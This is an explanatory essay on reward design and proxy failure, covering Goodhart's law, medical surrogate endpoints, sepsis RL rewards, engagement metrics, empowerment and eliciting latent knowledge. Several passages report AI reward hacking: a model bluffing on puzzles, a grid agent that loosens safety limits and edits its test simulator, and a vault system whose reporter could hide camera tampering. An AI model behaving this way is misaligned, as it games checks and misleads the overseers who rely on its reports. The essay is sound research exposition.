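The penalty prevented disaster every time. It also captured most of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin dosing, but only about a ninth in the pandemic task. These results use the best penalty strength, which a designer couldn't identify without access to the true reward. The insulin task shows that what the penalty measures also matters. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step barely differs from the reference policy in its actions, yet over time it can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In this task, a policy trained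 with a penalty on unusual actions, like the usual KL penalty for language models, failed to beat the reference policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation. Their bound on the true gain is

$$r g - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

It gives 0.2 and −0.4 in the two tutoring cases, so it is only slightly tighter there. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results in experiments than the earlier method gave, and steadier performance when the correlation varied.

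Both guarantees exclude any policy that does something the reference policy never does. If human tutors never pass answers to students during a test, the correlation gives no information about what happens when a tutor does. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that it is generally hard to guarantee any improvement, so the safe outcome may be a tutor no better than the one the school already had.

### From a diverging proxy to a catastrophe

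A proxy can diverge from the goal without doing much harm. Disaster requires further assumptions. One is that whatever the reward leaves out can fall far enough to ruin everything else, as in the earlier example of the 100-hour course.

How well a measure tracks the goal also depends on how often it is wildly wrong, which is to say on the tails of its error. Suppose the tutor tries 10,000 kinds of lesson, with true effects and test errors that both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 5. The top lesson will score about 27 points above average, and about 14 of those points will be real. Now suppose that one lesson in 1,000 leaks the test questions, which adds 50 points to its score and teaches nothing. Almost every lesson that scores 40 or more points above average will then be one that leaks questions, and these lessons are hardly better than the rest. In *On Goodhart's law, with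 an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether further optimisation is useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the strong form) depends on the tail of the error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to training with a KL penalty for departing from the original model. If large errors in the reward are rare enough, relaxing the penalty lets the true value grow without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The title slightly overstates this result, since training that fails to improve a model is wasted but not necessarily harmful.

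The most direct argument that optimising a measure can end in disaster is based on the agent's capability. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare a robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal. The first falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, while the second rearranges the world to suit its goal. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between these two outcomes. Their example is a coding agent that runs a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then edits the simulator that is supposed to test its code and gets its changes accepted, which an incompetent agent couldn't have done.

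Their theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a safe reward must contain:

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p} \times D$$

Here p is the largest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as good outcomes become rarer among those an arbitrary goal would produce. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale that tops out at 1, an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the reward needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. That is a lot of feedback, but feasible. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. Describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and a designer would need millions or billions of such descriptions because any given outcome will probably be unattainable. Their conclusion that the requirement is "prohibitive"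 depends on those guesses about size.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, with perfect generalisation within a group and none between groups, and argue that the requirement could stay just as large. But people's preferences have far more structure than that, and their paper leaves other forms of generalisation to future work. The theorem further assumes that the designer fixes the reward in advance and that the agent then maximises it with full knowledge of its environment. Today's models mostly stop training before deployment, and they don't explicitly maximise anything afterwards.

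The conclusion reverses for a less capable or more restrained agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a reward containing very little information can improve on doing nothing if the optimisation is gentle enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. It establishes that a suitable reward and a suitable amount of optimisation exist, but not how to find them.

The sceptics they cite include the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who rejects the idea that a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity yet fail to understand what people meant. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that models pick up human values early in training, and that developers can inspect and adjust the models in ways nobody can with a person. If that is right, an agent could fill in most of what the reward omits, and the independence assumption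 would be badly wrong. But understanding people is not quite enough. The model that learned to bluff on logic puzzles still had the right answers in its internal activity, and it bluffed because the reward favoured bluffing.

### The same results for approval rewards

Most of this mathematics doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. Skalse and colleagues' theorems and Karwowski and colleagues' geometric argument apply to reward models as well as test scores. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", and advise designers to train with them in a controlled setting and check the resulting policy before deploying it. The language model in Laidlaw and colleagues' table was also trained on a reward model, with a larger reward model used as a substitute for the true reward.

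Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describes a fixed measure, such as a test, better than it describes a human rater. A score on a test of thirty equations depends only on the student's answers to those equations. A teacher who reads the transcript of a lesson can see that the student is exhausted and mark the lesson down, even if nobody told her to watch for tiredness. Her rating leaves out only what she can't see or doesn't care about. A reward model trained on her ratings loses some of this advantage on lessons unlike the ones she rated.

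Human approval may also be a safer reward than a measured outcome because very large errors may be rarer. Kwa and colleagues measured the errors of existing reward models and found them consistent with this pattern, known as light tails. They warn that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities, so rewards from other sources may be worse. A test score with a maximum of 100 can't be wrong by more than 100 points, but the error in a profit figure or a count of page views has no such limit.

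Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers reward models that score outcomes, including those trained on human comparisons, but not rewards for the actions themselves. For example, it would not apply if a teacher approved each step of an AI tutor's lesson plan before the tutor carried it out, as long as her approval counted only for that step and the tutor gained nothing by steering her later judgements. But that protection brings back the limit that Silver and Sutton attribute to prejudgement, because the tutor is rewarded only for steps the teacher recognises as good. A designer who rewards outcomes, by contrast, can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

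## How should the quantities be chosen?

Silver and Sutton list more than twenty quantities that could serve as grounded rewards, including exam results, profit, likes, energy consumption and pain. They suggest that a neural network could combine the ones that suit a user's goal, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter. The user's satisfaction could then correct the combination over time. This does not settle which quantities stay useful once a learner tries to change them. Doctors and economists have worked on this problem for decades, because they too judge treatments and employees by measures that are easier to get than the outcome they want.

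### Fewer irregular beats, more deaths

A heart attack can cause extra heartbeats. These can turn into a fatal rhythm, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. Researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

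After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Irregular rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because more patients were dying on it.

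A medical program rewarded for reducing extra heartbeats would have learned to prescribe these drugs. The beat counts were accurate and nobody had tampered with them, but the drugs also affected damaged hearts in a way the counts didn't measure.

A reading can also improve because patients die. In a smaller trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, 2 of the 24 treated patients with recordings in week six had severe irregular heart rhythms, compared with 13 of the 34 on placebo. By then, 9 of the 48 patients given lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 given placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* notes that the investigators still called the drug effective against arrhythmia. In *Surrogate endpoints and competing risk of death in cardiac arrest research*, McCredie and Scales (2016) describe deaths as a serious obstacle to measuring such readings at all. Similarly, a tutor's class average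 can rise because the weakest students have quit.

### Prentice's conditions

Medical researchers call a reading that replaces the outcome they care about a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a trial can rely on one. The treatment must affect the reading, it must affect the outcome, and the reading must predict the outcome. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Once the reading is known, knowing which treatment the patient received must add nothing to the prediction:

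$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{reading}, \text{treatment}) = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{reading})$$

Suppose students who score 70 after ordinary lessons can solve 65% of unfamiliar problems, while students who score 70 after drill can solve 45%. The score predicts problem-solving in both groups, but the last condition fails because students with the same score solve fewer problems after drill. The condition also fails for the arrhythmia drugs. Patients taking them had fewer extra beats but died more often, so the change in beats can't account for the drugs' whole effect on survival.

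Checking these conditions requires a trial that measures the outcome as well as the reading, and the result applies only to the treatments and patients in that trial. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that doctors applied even the finding of harm too broadly, by withholding flecainide from people with heart conditions that the trial never studied. This limit is a problem for reward design because an AI system keeps finding new methods as it learns. A test score that met Prentice's conditions for last year's lessons may not meet them for a new kind of lesson that the tutor discovers next month.

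### Effort moves to what is measured

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom studied the same problem in employment. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores, which might lead teachers to neglect curiosity and clear writing.

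In the simplest case, the employer can measure only the first of two tasks. Let B₁ and B₂ be what an extra hour on each is worth to the employer, and let k be the number of hours on the second task that an extra hour on the first displaces. Leaving risk aside, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

$$B_1 - k B_2$$

If the measured task is worth 1 an hour, the other is worth 2, and k is 0.3, the employer should pay 0.4 an hour for the measured task. At k = 0.5 the best rate is zero, even if the employer can measure that task perfectly. The square-root example in the previous section had the same structure, because every hour of drill displaced an hour of something else. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's result, how strongly to reward a reading also depends on what the reward crowds out.

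It also relies on workers doing some of the unmeasured task without being paid for it. An AI tutor does unrewarded work only because of habits from earlier training, and enough optimisation can remove those habits.

How large k is in teaching seems to depend on the test. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a programme in Kenya that gave teachers prizes for exam results. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but most of the gain didn't carry over to other exams. Teachers held more preparation sessions but set no more homework and attended no more often. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) found better results in India, where teachers earned bonuses for the average rise in their students' scores, which is a measured-change reward. After two years, students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than students in comparison schools.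 They also did better in science and social studies, which earned no bonuses. The Indian tests included conceptual questions as well as routine ones, which may have made drilling a less effective way to earn bonuses.

### Predicting an outcome that arrives too late

Sometimes the designer can measure the right outcome but would have to wait years for it. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed the surrogate index in 2019 for such cases. Researchers take records of people whose long-term outcome is already known and fit a formula that predicts it from several early measurements. They then apply the formula to people in a new experiment and compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

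The test case was a job-training programme in California with nine years of follow-up. The index used employment in the first year and a half and closely estimated the programme's effect on employment over all nine years. The method relies on two assumptions. Prentice's last condition must hold for all the early readings taken together, and the relationship between the readings and the outcome must be the same in the old records and the new experiment.

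Researchers have used a similar prediction as a reward. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a network to predict a patient's chance of dying, f, and rewards the fall in its log-odds:

$$r = \log\frac{f_{\text{before}}}{1 - f_{\text{before}}} - \log\frac{f_{\text{after}}}{1 - f_{\text{after}}}$$

If a treatment lowers the predicted risk from 20% to 10%, the reward is 0.81. With this reward, the weights on the individual readings come from data, which is better than guessing them. But a learner that optimises the prediction will favour any treatment that lowers it, including some that change how the readings relate to the actual risk. A predictor fitted to untreated heart patients would have learned that fewer extra heartbeats mean lower risk, so it would have rewarded encainide, which suppressed extra beats but increased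 deaths.

### Rewards for treating sepsis

The three-term sepsis reward designed by Raghu and colleagues shows that even a simple formula can be badly weighted. A fall in lactate of 1 millimole per litre within four hours adds 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52, to the reward. The organ-failure score, SOFA, would have to fall by about 12 points on its 24-point scale to add as much. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) describes most such intermediate rewards as ad hoc, and says researchers typically don't verify that maximising them is a reasonable clinical goal.

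Because the function flattens large changes in lactate, a rise and an equal fall no longer always cancel, as they would if the reward used plain changes. The program loses about 2 points for a sudden rise of 4 units. If lactate then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four steps, the program gains about 6.1 points. The patient's lactate is back where it started, but the program is 4.1 points ahead before discounting. Raghu and colleagues don't report that their system exploited this, and a system trained on old records can't experiment on patients, but the formula would give a higher reward for a sudden rise followed by a gradual fall than for no change.

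The SOFA score has a different weakness because part of it depends on the patient's dose of drugs that raise blood pressure (*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), and the program controls that dose. Under the standard scoring rules, stopping a high dose can take 3 points off the score even if the patient's blood pressure then drops. The score also moves in coarse steps. In an example from *TECM* (2025), platelet counts of 149 and 102 score the same, but 99 scores a point worse.

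Rewarding survival alone avoids all of this. The AI Clinician, a sepsis system that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, earned 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 otherwise. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) calls such rewards simpler and harder to misspecify. But the system makes a decision for every four hours of a three-day record, so it gets only one reward after about 18 decisions, and rewards this infrequent can slow learning. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) reports that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned about ten times more slowly when rewarded only for wins and losses than when rewarded for a weighted sum of game statistics. Frequent rewards, however, can teach the wrong behavior. Mathewson also describes Sony's racing program, which earned reward for progress around the track and learned to follow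 a fast opponent because overtaking risked a crash. Its designers had to add a reward for passing.

Survival is also a crude target, since it treats a patient who walks out of hospital the same as one who leaves on permanent dialysis. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on records of sepsis patients. For one of these rewards, a language model read doctors' discharge summaries and scored each patient's course from 1 to 5, and a reward model learned from pairs of patients with different scores. The table shows how closely patients' total rewards correlated with their outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

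| Reward | Days free of organ support | Death | Condition at discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from discharge summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | 0.41 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | 0.30 | −0.63 | 0.40 |
| Early-warning score and survival | 0.22 | −0.48 | 0.41 |

Adding SOFA scores and lactate levels to survival didn't make the reward track recovery better. Using the doctors' summaries did, and these are human judgements written after the doctors had seen how treatment turned out. Some of the summaries' advantage arises because they describe the same organ support and recovery that the comparison measures. Policies trained on the first three rewards had similar associations with survival, but the policy trained on summaries was associated with faster recovery and lower doses.

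None of these comparisons shows that a policy would help patients, because researchers estimated the policies' effects from records of what doctors did. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran 17,550 such evaluations and found that the best algorithm changed with the reward and the evaluation method. Under the reward based on SOFA, every reinforcement-learning policy won fewer comparisons than a program that imitated doctors. Under some evaluation methods, even naive policies such as random dosing appeared to beat doctors, which suggests that those methods are unreliable.

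*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a study of 14,453 patients, has similar problems. The researchers trained a program to decide when patients already receiving noradrenaline should also get vasopressin. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. The odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the program's. But this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave every part of the reward the same weight.

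The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of that study, lists the weights. The program earned 1 point for each hour a patient survived and lost 20 for a death, so a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours and one who died there after 44 each added 24 points. It also earned 3 points whenever SOFA fell and 1 point whenever the noradrenaline dose fell, with no listed penalty when either rose. Vasopressin reduces the need for noradrenaline, so the program could earn points by replacing noradrenaline with vasopressin.

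Kalimouttou and colleagues haven't tested their rule prospectively on patients. The AI Clinician has reached a pilot in two London hospital trusts, but the outcomes listed in MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* include whether doctors consider its doses appropriate, a judgement made before the dose's effect is known. Trials of other decision aids suggest that a better reading may not mean a healthier patient. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. In eight, the aid improved some measure of the care process, such as following a protocol, and in two it reduced deaths.

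### Clicks and stated preferences

Social media companies have long used measured quantities, usually clicks, replies and time spent, to decide what people see. In 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether this gives users what they want. They recruited about 800 Twitter users and collected the posts Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for each user, along with the latest posts from the accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about both sets without knowing which was which.

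Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so clicks do carry some information about what people value. But users didn't prefer the political posts it chose, and said those posts made them feel worse about their opponents. Of those posts, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of the latest political posts.

Milli and colleagues then ranked the same posts by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and hostility, but it also showed users more posts from their own side relative to the other side. People's reports were a better guide to what they wanted than their clicks were, but giving people what they want may not be good for public debate. The experiment reordered posts only once. A system trained on these reports for months could learn to influence them, as the chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up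 ratings did.

### Easy goals crowding out hard ones

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, argued in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that the same thing could happen to society. Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Today people pursue the harder goals by reasoning about them, which competes reasonably well with optimising the easy ones. Christiano expects optimisation to gain the advantage as machine learning improves. He predicts that companies will increase profit partly by manipulating customers, and that officials will respond with new measures, which will work for a while until optimisation makes them unreliable too.

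In his account, the early stages look like success because the measures track real benefits and many people get richer. By the time the measures no longer track what people care about, the systems optimising them may be too embedded in the economy, and too good at producing reassuring readings, for anyone to change course.

The argument depends on whether measurement can keep up with optimisation. There is some hope from medicine, where researchers found the harm done by the arrhythmia drugs by counting deaths instead of irregular heartbeats. But flecainide had been on the American market for about four years by then, and a learner might find new ways to improve a reading much faster than a trial can count deaths. AI may also make hard goals easier to measure, as the language model did when it read thousands of discharge summaries. Christiano's essay doesn't estimate whether measurement or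 optimisation will improve faster, so it is better read as a warning about a possible trend than as a forecast based on evidence.

### Rewarding a person's power to reach their own goals

If every specific quantity leaves something out, a designer could try rewarding a general one, such as empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next. In a predictable world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person could bring about within a set time. Someone who can bring about 8 situations has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. An assistant rewarded for increases in empowerment would receive 2 for raising that number to 32, which is 5 bits, without having to know which situations the person wants.

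Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Their assistant learned to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. These results are promising, but the training relied on how predictable the next piece of text was, which is only a proxy for empowerment.

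*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports that in small simulated worlds with more than one person, assistants that increased one person's empowerment often reduced another's, for instance by blocking their way. Rewarding everyone's empowerment together helped, though the person being assisted did somewhat worse. Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed a measure that counts people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, gives extra weight to those with the least power, and is meant to be maximised only gently. They worked out its consequences in simple examples. Computing it requires a model of what people can do and how they behave.

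It matters when the quantity is measured. A tutor that fills in the routine steps of an equation increases what a student can achieve this afternoon, but it takes away practice she needs. A better measure would be what she can do later without the tutor, which brings the designer back to something like a test. Some people also want fewer options, as when a student asks the tutor to block her games until she finishes her homework.

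### Choosing the tutor's reward

The tutor's designers can apply these lessons in six steps. The numbers below are invented.

1. Name the target before choosing a test. "Better at algebra" is too vague to check. "Can solve unfamiliar algebra problems alone, six weeks after the last lesson" is something a teacher could establish in a half-hour interview, even if interviews are too expensive to use as the everyday reward.

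2. List every way the score could rise without the target. The student could memorise question types, learn to eliminate wrong answers, get help during the test or have had a bad day at the first one. Weak students could quit and drop out of the average. The designers can close some of these routes immediately, by writing new questions for each test and counting students who quit at their starting score or below.

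3. Check that raising the score raises the target. It isn't enough that good students do well on both. The designers assign students at random to different kinds of lesson and compare the effects. If questioning adds 8 points to the score and 7 to the interview mark, while drill adds 12 and 2, the score ranks the lessons the wrong way round and needs changing. They have to repeat the check when the tutor starts teaching in a new way.

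4. Set the horizon and the weights. A test on the last day rewards cramming, so the final test comes six weeks later. Records of past students can supply the weights. Suppose each point on the standard test predicts 0.3 marks on next year's exam, and each point on unfamiliar word problems predicts 0.5. A tutor that adds 15 and 10 points earns 9.5, while one that adds 30 points on the standard test alone earns 9. With equal weights of 0.4, the second tutor would win by 12 to 10. When a small change in the weights reverses the result like this, the designers need better evidence about the weights before they train anything.

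5. Measure the harm the tutor is most likely to do. A tutor rewarded for scores may take too much of the student's time, so the designers record hours of study, sleep, marks in other subjects and whether she still wants to study maths. Limits suit some of these better than weights, because a tutor can make up for a penalty on lost sleep with a high enough score but can't exceed a cap of five hours a week. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise found that employers can sometimes do better by restricting an activity than by paying more for the alternative.

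6. Keep one good measure out of the reward. The interview is the natural choice, with a sample of students and an examiner who doesn't know how the tutor taught them. If scores keep rising after interview marks have stopped, the designers should stop training and find out why; a gap of this kind can also be a sign of tampering. They should consult the interviews sparingly, because choosing the best of fifty tutors by interview mark would make the interview one more target of the optimisation.

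## Can a reward refer to the world itself and not only to a reading of it?

A reward function receives only readings of the world. An interview six weeks after the last lesson is a better guide to what a student knows than a standard test, but the interview mark is still a reading. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) ask how a system could learn to pursue "environmental goals", which are goals about the state of the world, instead of the sensory data that normally go with them.

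Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that should put food in a room. The designers might place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings from food as good, or have a person press a reward button whenever there is food in the room. If the system can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one to both the camera and the person, the training data doesn't rule out this trick, because the readings and the food went together in every example. More examples of the same kind wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. More sensors would make the trick harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that adding them would work against highly capable systems. Rewarding a change doesn't help either, since a rise from 40 to 55 is only a difference between two readings.

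### Definitions built from readings

A more careful definition does not by itself close the gap between what a designer means and what the code receives. Silver and Sutton suggested step counts as part of a reward for someone who wants to get fitter. The designer means steps taken, but the code receives steps registered by a tracker, which may count a shaken wrist and miss steps taken while pushing a pram. If the designer defines a step as whatever the tracker registers, the reward becomes exact, but it still counts wrist shakes that don't make anyone fitter. Defining a step as a foot leaving the ground and landing further forward is closer to what the designer means, but the code then needs a way to detect foot movements.

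Some facts produce no reading when the reward is due. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes points out that a reward function can penalise a big spider in the field of view but can't directly detect one that is nearby and out of sight. A learner penalised only for seeing spiders could avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. Similarly, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes thinks the human brain avoids this problem because learned predictors feed into the reward, so merely believing that a spider is nearby feels bad. An artificial system could likewise be rewarded for what its model of the world contains instead of what its sensors show, although it may then gain reward by distorting its beliefs.

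### Finding the right variable in a model

To reward a fact in a system's model of the world, the designer has to find where the model represents it. Taylor and colleagues suggest doing this by example. A person puts a real sandwich in the room, and the designers record the state G that the system then takes the world to be in. Afterwards, the system scores any state S by its closeness to G:

$$U(S) = -\lVert f(S) - f(G) \rVert^2$$

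Here f summarises a state in a few numbers. The designers choose f so that these numbers predict what the system would observe after further actions. A printed photograph of a sandwich and a rock may give the same camera image and scale reading as a real sandwich for now, but moving the camera would reveal the fake. The fake and the real sandwich therefore lead to different predictions, so f should assign them numbers that are far apart.

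The method fails if the system unplugs its sensors and connects itself to a simulated world in which every future observation is what a real sandwich would produce. Taylor and colleagues propose that f should also change slowly. Just before the switch, the system could still have looked at the empty plate, so that state is far from G. If the distance is 10 and f can move by at most 1 per step, the first simulated state is still at least 9 away. They say the idea still needs to be formalised and tested. A system that entered the simulation gradually, over ten or more steps, might still get close to G.

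In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth considers goals that depend on things people infer and never see directly, which include most of what they care about. People want others to be happy, not just look happy, including people they will never meet. But "happiness" is a variable in a person's own model of the world, and another model may have no matching variable. Wentworth's extreme example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts, for which an accurate model of the world has no variable.

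An AI system trying to help such a person may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but the thing the person values may not be defined in a better one. The same problem could arise with knowledge of algebra. A model trained to predict a student's answers might contain thousands of numbers for separate habits and none for "understands equations", either because the understanding is spread across many of those numbers or because the teacher's idea of understanding lumps together unrelated skills.

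Asking people to compare outcomes has the same problem. Wentworth imagines a system that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the news never covered. The system may infer that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

The difficulty varies by concept. Wentworth grants that "tree" refers to a real pattern, which even an alien with a very different model would find useful for prediction. A commenter on the essay adds that when a valued thing turns out not to exist, its replacement should depend on what the person would want, not on a general rule. For example, a teacher who learned that "understanding" was four separate skills could say which of them she cared about.

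### When the model changes

Even if the designer finds the right variable, it may disappear from the system's model as the system learns. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of things and states a model uses to describe the world, and a goal written in one ontology may have no meaning in the one that replaces it.

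The standard example is a system that makes diamonds. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that researchers chose diamond because its definition seems exact: carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines programmers who write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's first model of physics and counts the diamond. The system then learns a better model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, in which the tool finds no atoms. If the system gives the new model a probability of 99.9999%, every plan scores zero under that model, so its choices depend entirely on the one-in-a-million chance that the model is wrong. It would act as though carbon atoms of the old kind were hiding somewhere. A physicist would tell it to look for nuclei with six protons, but Soares wants a system that can work this out for itself.

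De Blanc's approach is to translate the old goal into the new model. Let q(s′ | s) be the probability that state s in the new model corresponds to state s′ in the old one. The new state's value is then

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} q(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To find q, he looks for translations between the old and new models, in both directions, that let each stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect in the new model. Both models should also predict similar observations.

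He tested this on an agent whose goal is to be at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first models the corridor as having four places, then learns that it has five. It can move left or right and can detect only whether it is at an end. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each old end with the corresponding new end and split the new middle place about evenly between the two old inner places. The right-hand end therefore kept a value of 1 and everywhere else got 0, as common sense suggests. If the goal had been the third of the four places, the same translation would have given the new fourth place a value of 1 and the new middle place about 0.5.

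The example is easy because the agent can see the ends. The method compares states only by how they respond to actions and the sensor readings they produce. If the model treats a diamond and a perfect fake alike in both respects, the method gives no basis for matching "diamond" to one rather than the other. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and presents it as a starting point.

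### The guarded diamond

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu turned these worries into a more practical question in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. If the system's model contains the fact in a form nobody can read, could training make the system report it? They pose the question with a story about a vault.

An AI system runs a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. Its core is a predictor that takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best. Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them may let a thief take the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows it still in place. The video looks perfect, but the predictor could hardly have predicted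 it correctly without representing the screen somewhere in its calculations, and that information about the screen is the latent knowledge.

The obvious remedy is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But two quite different reporters would pass this training:

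- The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. When the thief uses a screen, it answers no.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. When the thief uses a screen, it answers yes.

The translator and the simulator give the same answer to every training question, because people only labelled cases they understood, so the translator can't fit the data better than the simulator. If people get even one label wrong, the simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake.

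The same thing could happen to the tutor's designers. They might train a reporter to answer "Did the student work this out herself?" using lessons where a teacher is certain of the answer, then reward the tutor for the reported rise in what the student can do alone. If the reporter has learned to predict the teacher's verdict, the designers are again rewarding human approval, even though they believe they are rewarding a measured change.

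### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues worked through possible solutions as a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other describes a conceivable case, however unlikely, in which it would produce the human simulator. A counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but doesn't show how often it would fail in practice.

The first proposals try to improve the labels. A person could operate the vault, trick other people and then label what really happened. This catches a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows. AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but explaining a discovery may take far more computation than making it. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much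 less computation to train than one that can also explain why. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may have no variable for "diamond", which brings back the pointers problem.

Other proposals keep the labels and penalise some feature that the human simulator should have:

| What training penalises | Why this should count against the simulator | How the simulator could still win |
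|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translation grows more complex with the predictor, while simulation doesn't |
| Computing time | It has to run that model to answer even one question | The reasoning needed in training may be cheap |
| Use of the finished video | The translator can answer from earlier steps in the calculation | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear that a theft will happen |
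| Inconsistent answers | It reports tampering in one case and misses it in a nearly identical one | It can learn to give answers that pass people's checks |

In the third counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. Once the thief controls the camera, a reporter can predict what people will believe, so it can answer "the diamond is safe" without working out whether the thief takes the diamond.

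Christiano and colleagues thought the second and fourth counterexamples were the weakest and suspected that a clever choice of training data might defeat them. Another suggestion was to ask the predictor what additional sensors would show. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* replies that for some kinds of tampering, no possible sensor would reveal what happened.

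In 2021 Christiano gave a 50% chance that the problem has a solution that works even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### Looking for the cause of a reading

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022) proposes a way to do without the reporter. Designers would start with data that contain no tampering and find the normal reason why the predicted video shows a diamond, which is that the diamond stayed in the vault. They would then check whether the same reason applies to each new plan. If the video shows a diamond because of a screen, the normal reason does not apply and the system raises an alarm.

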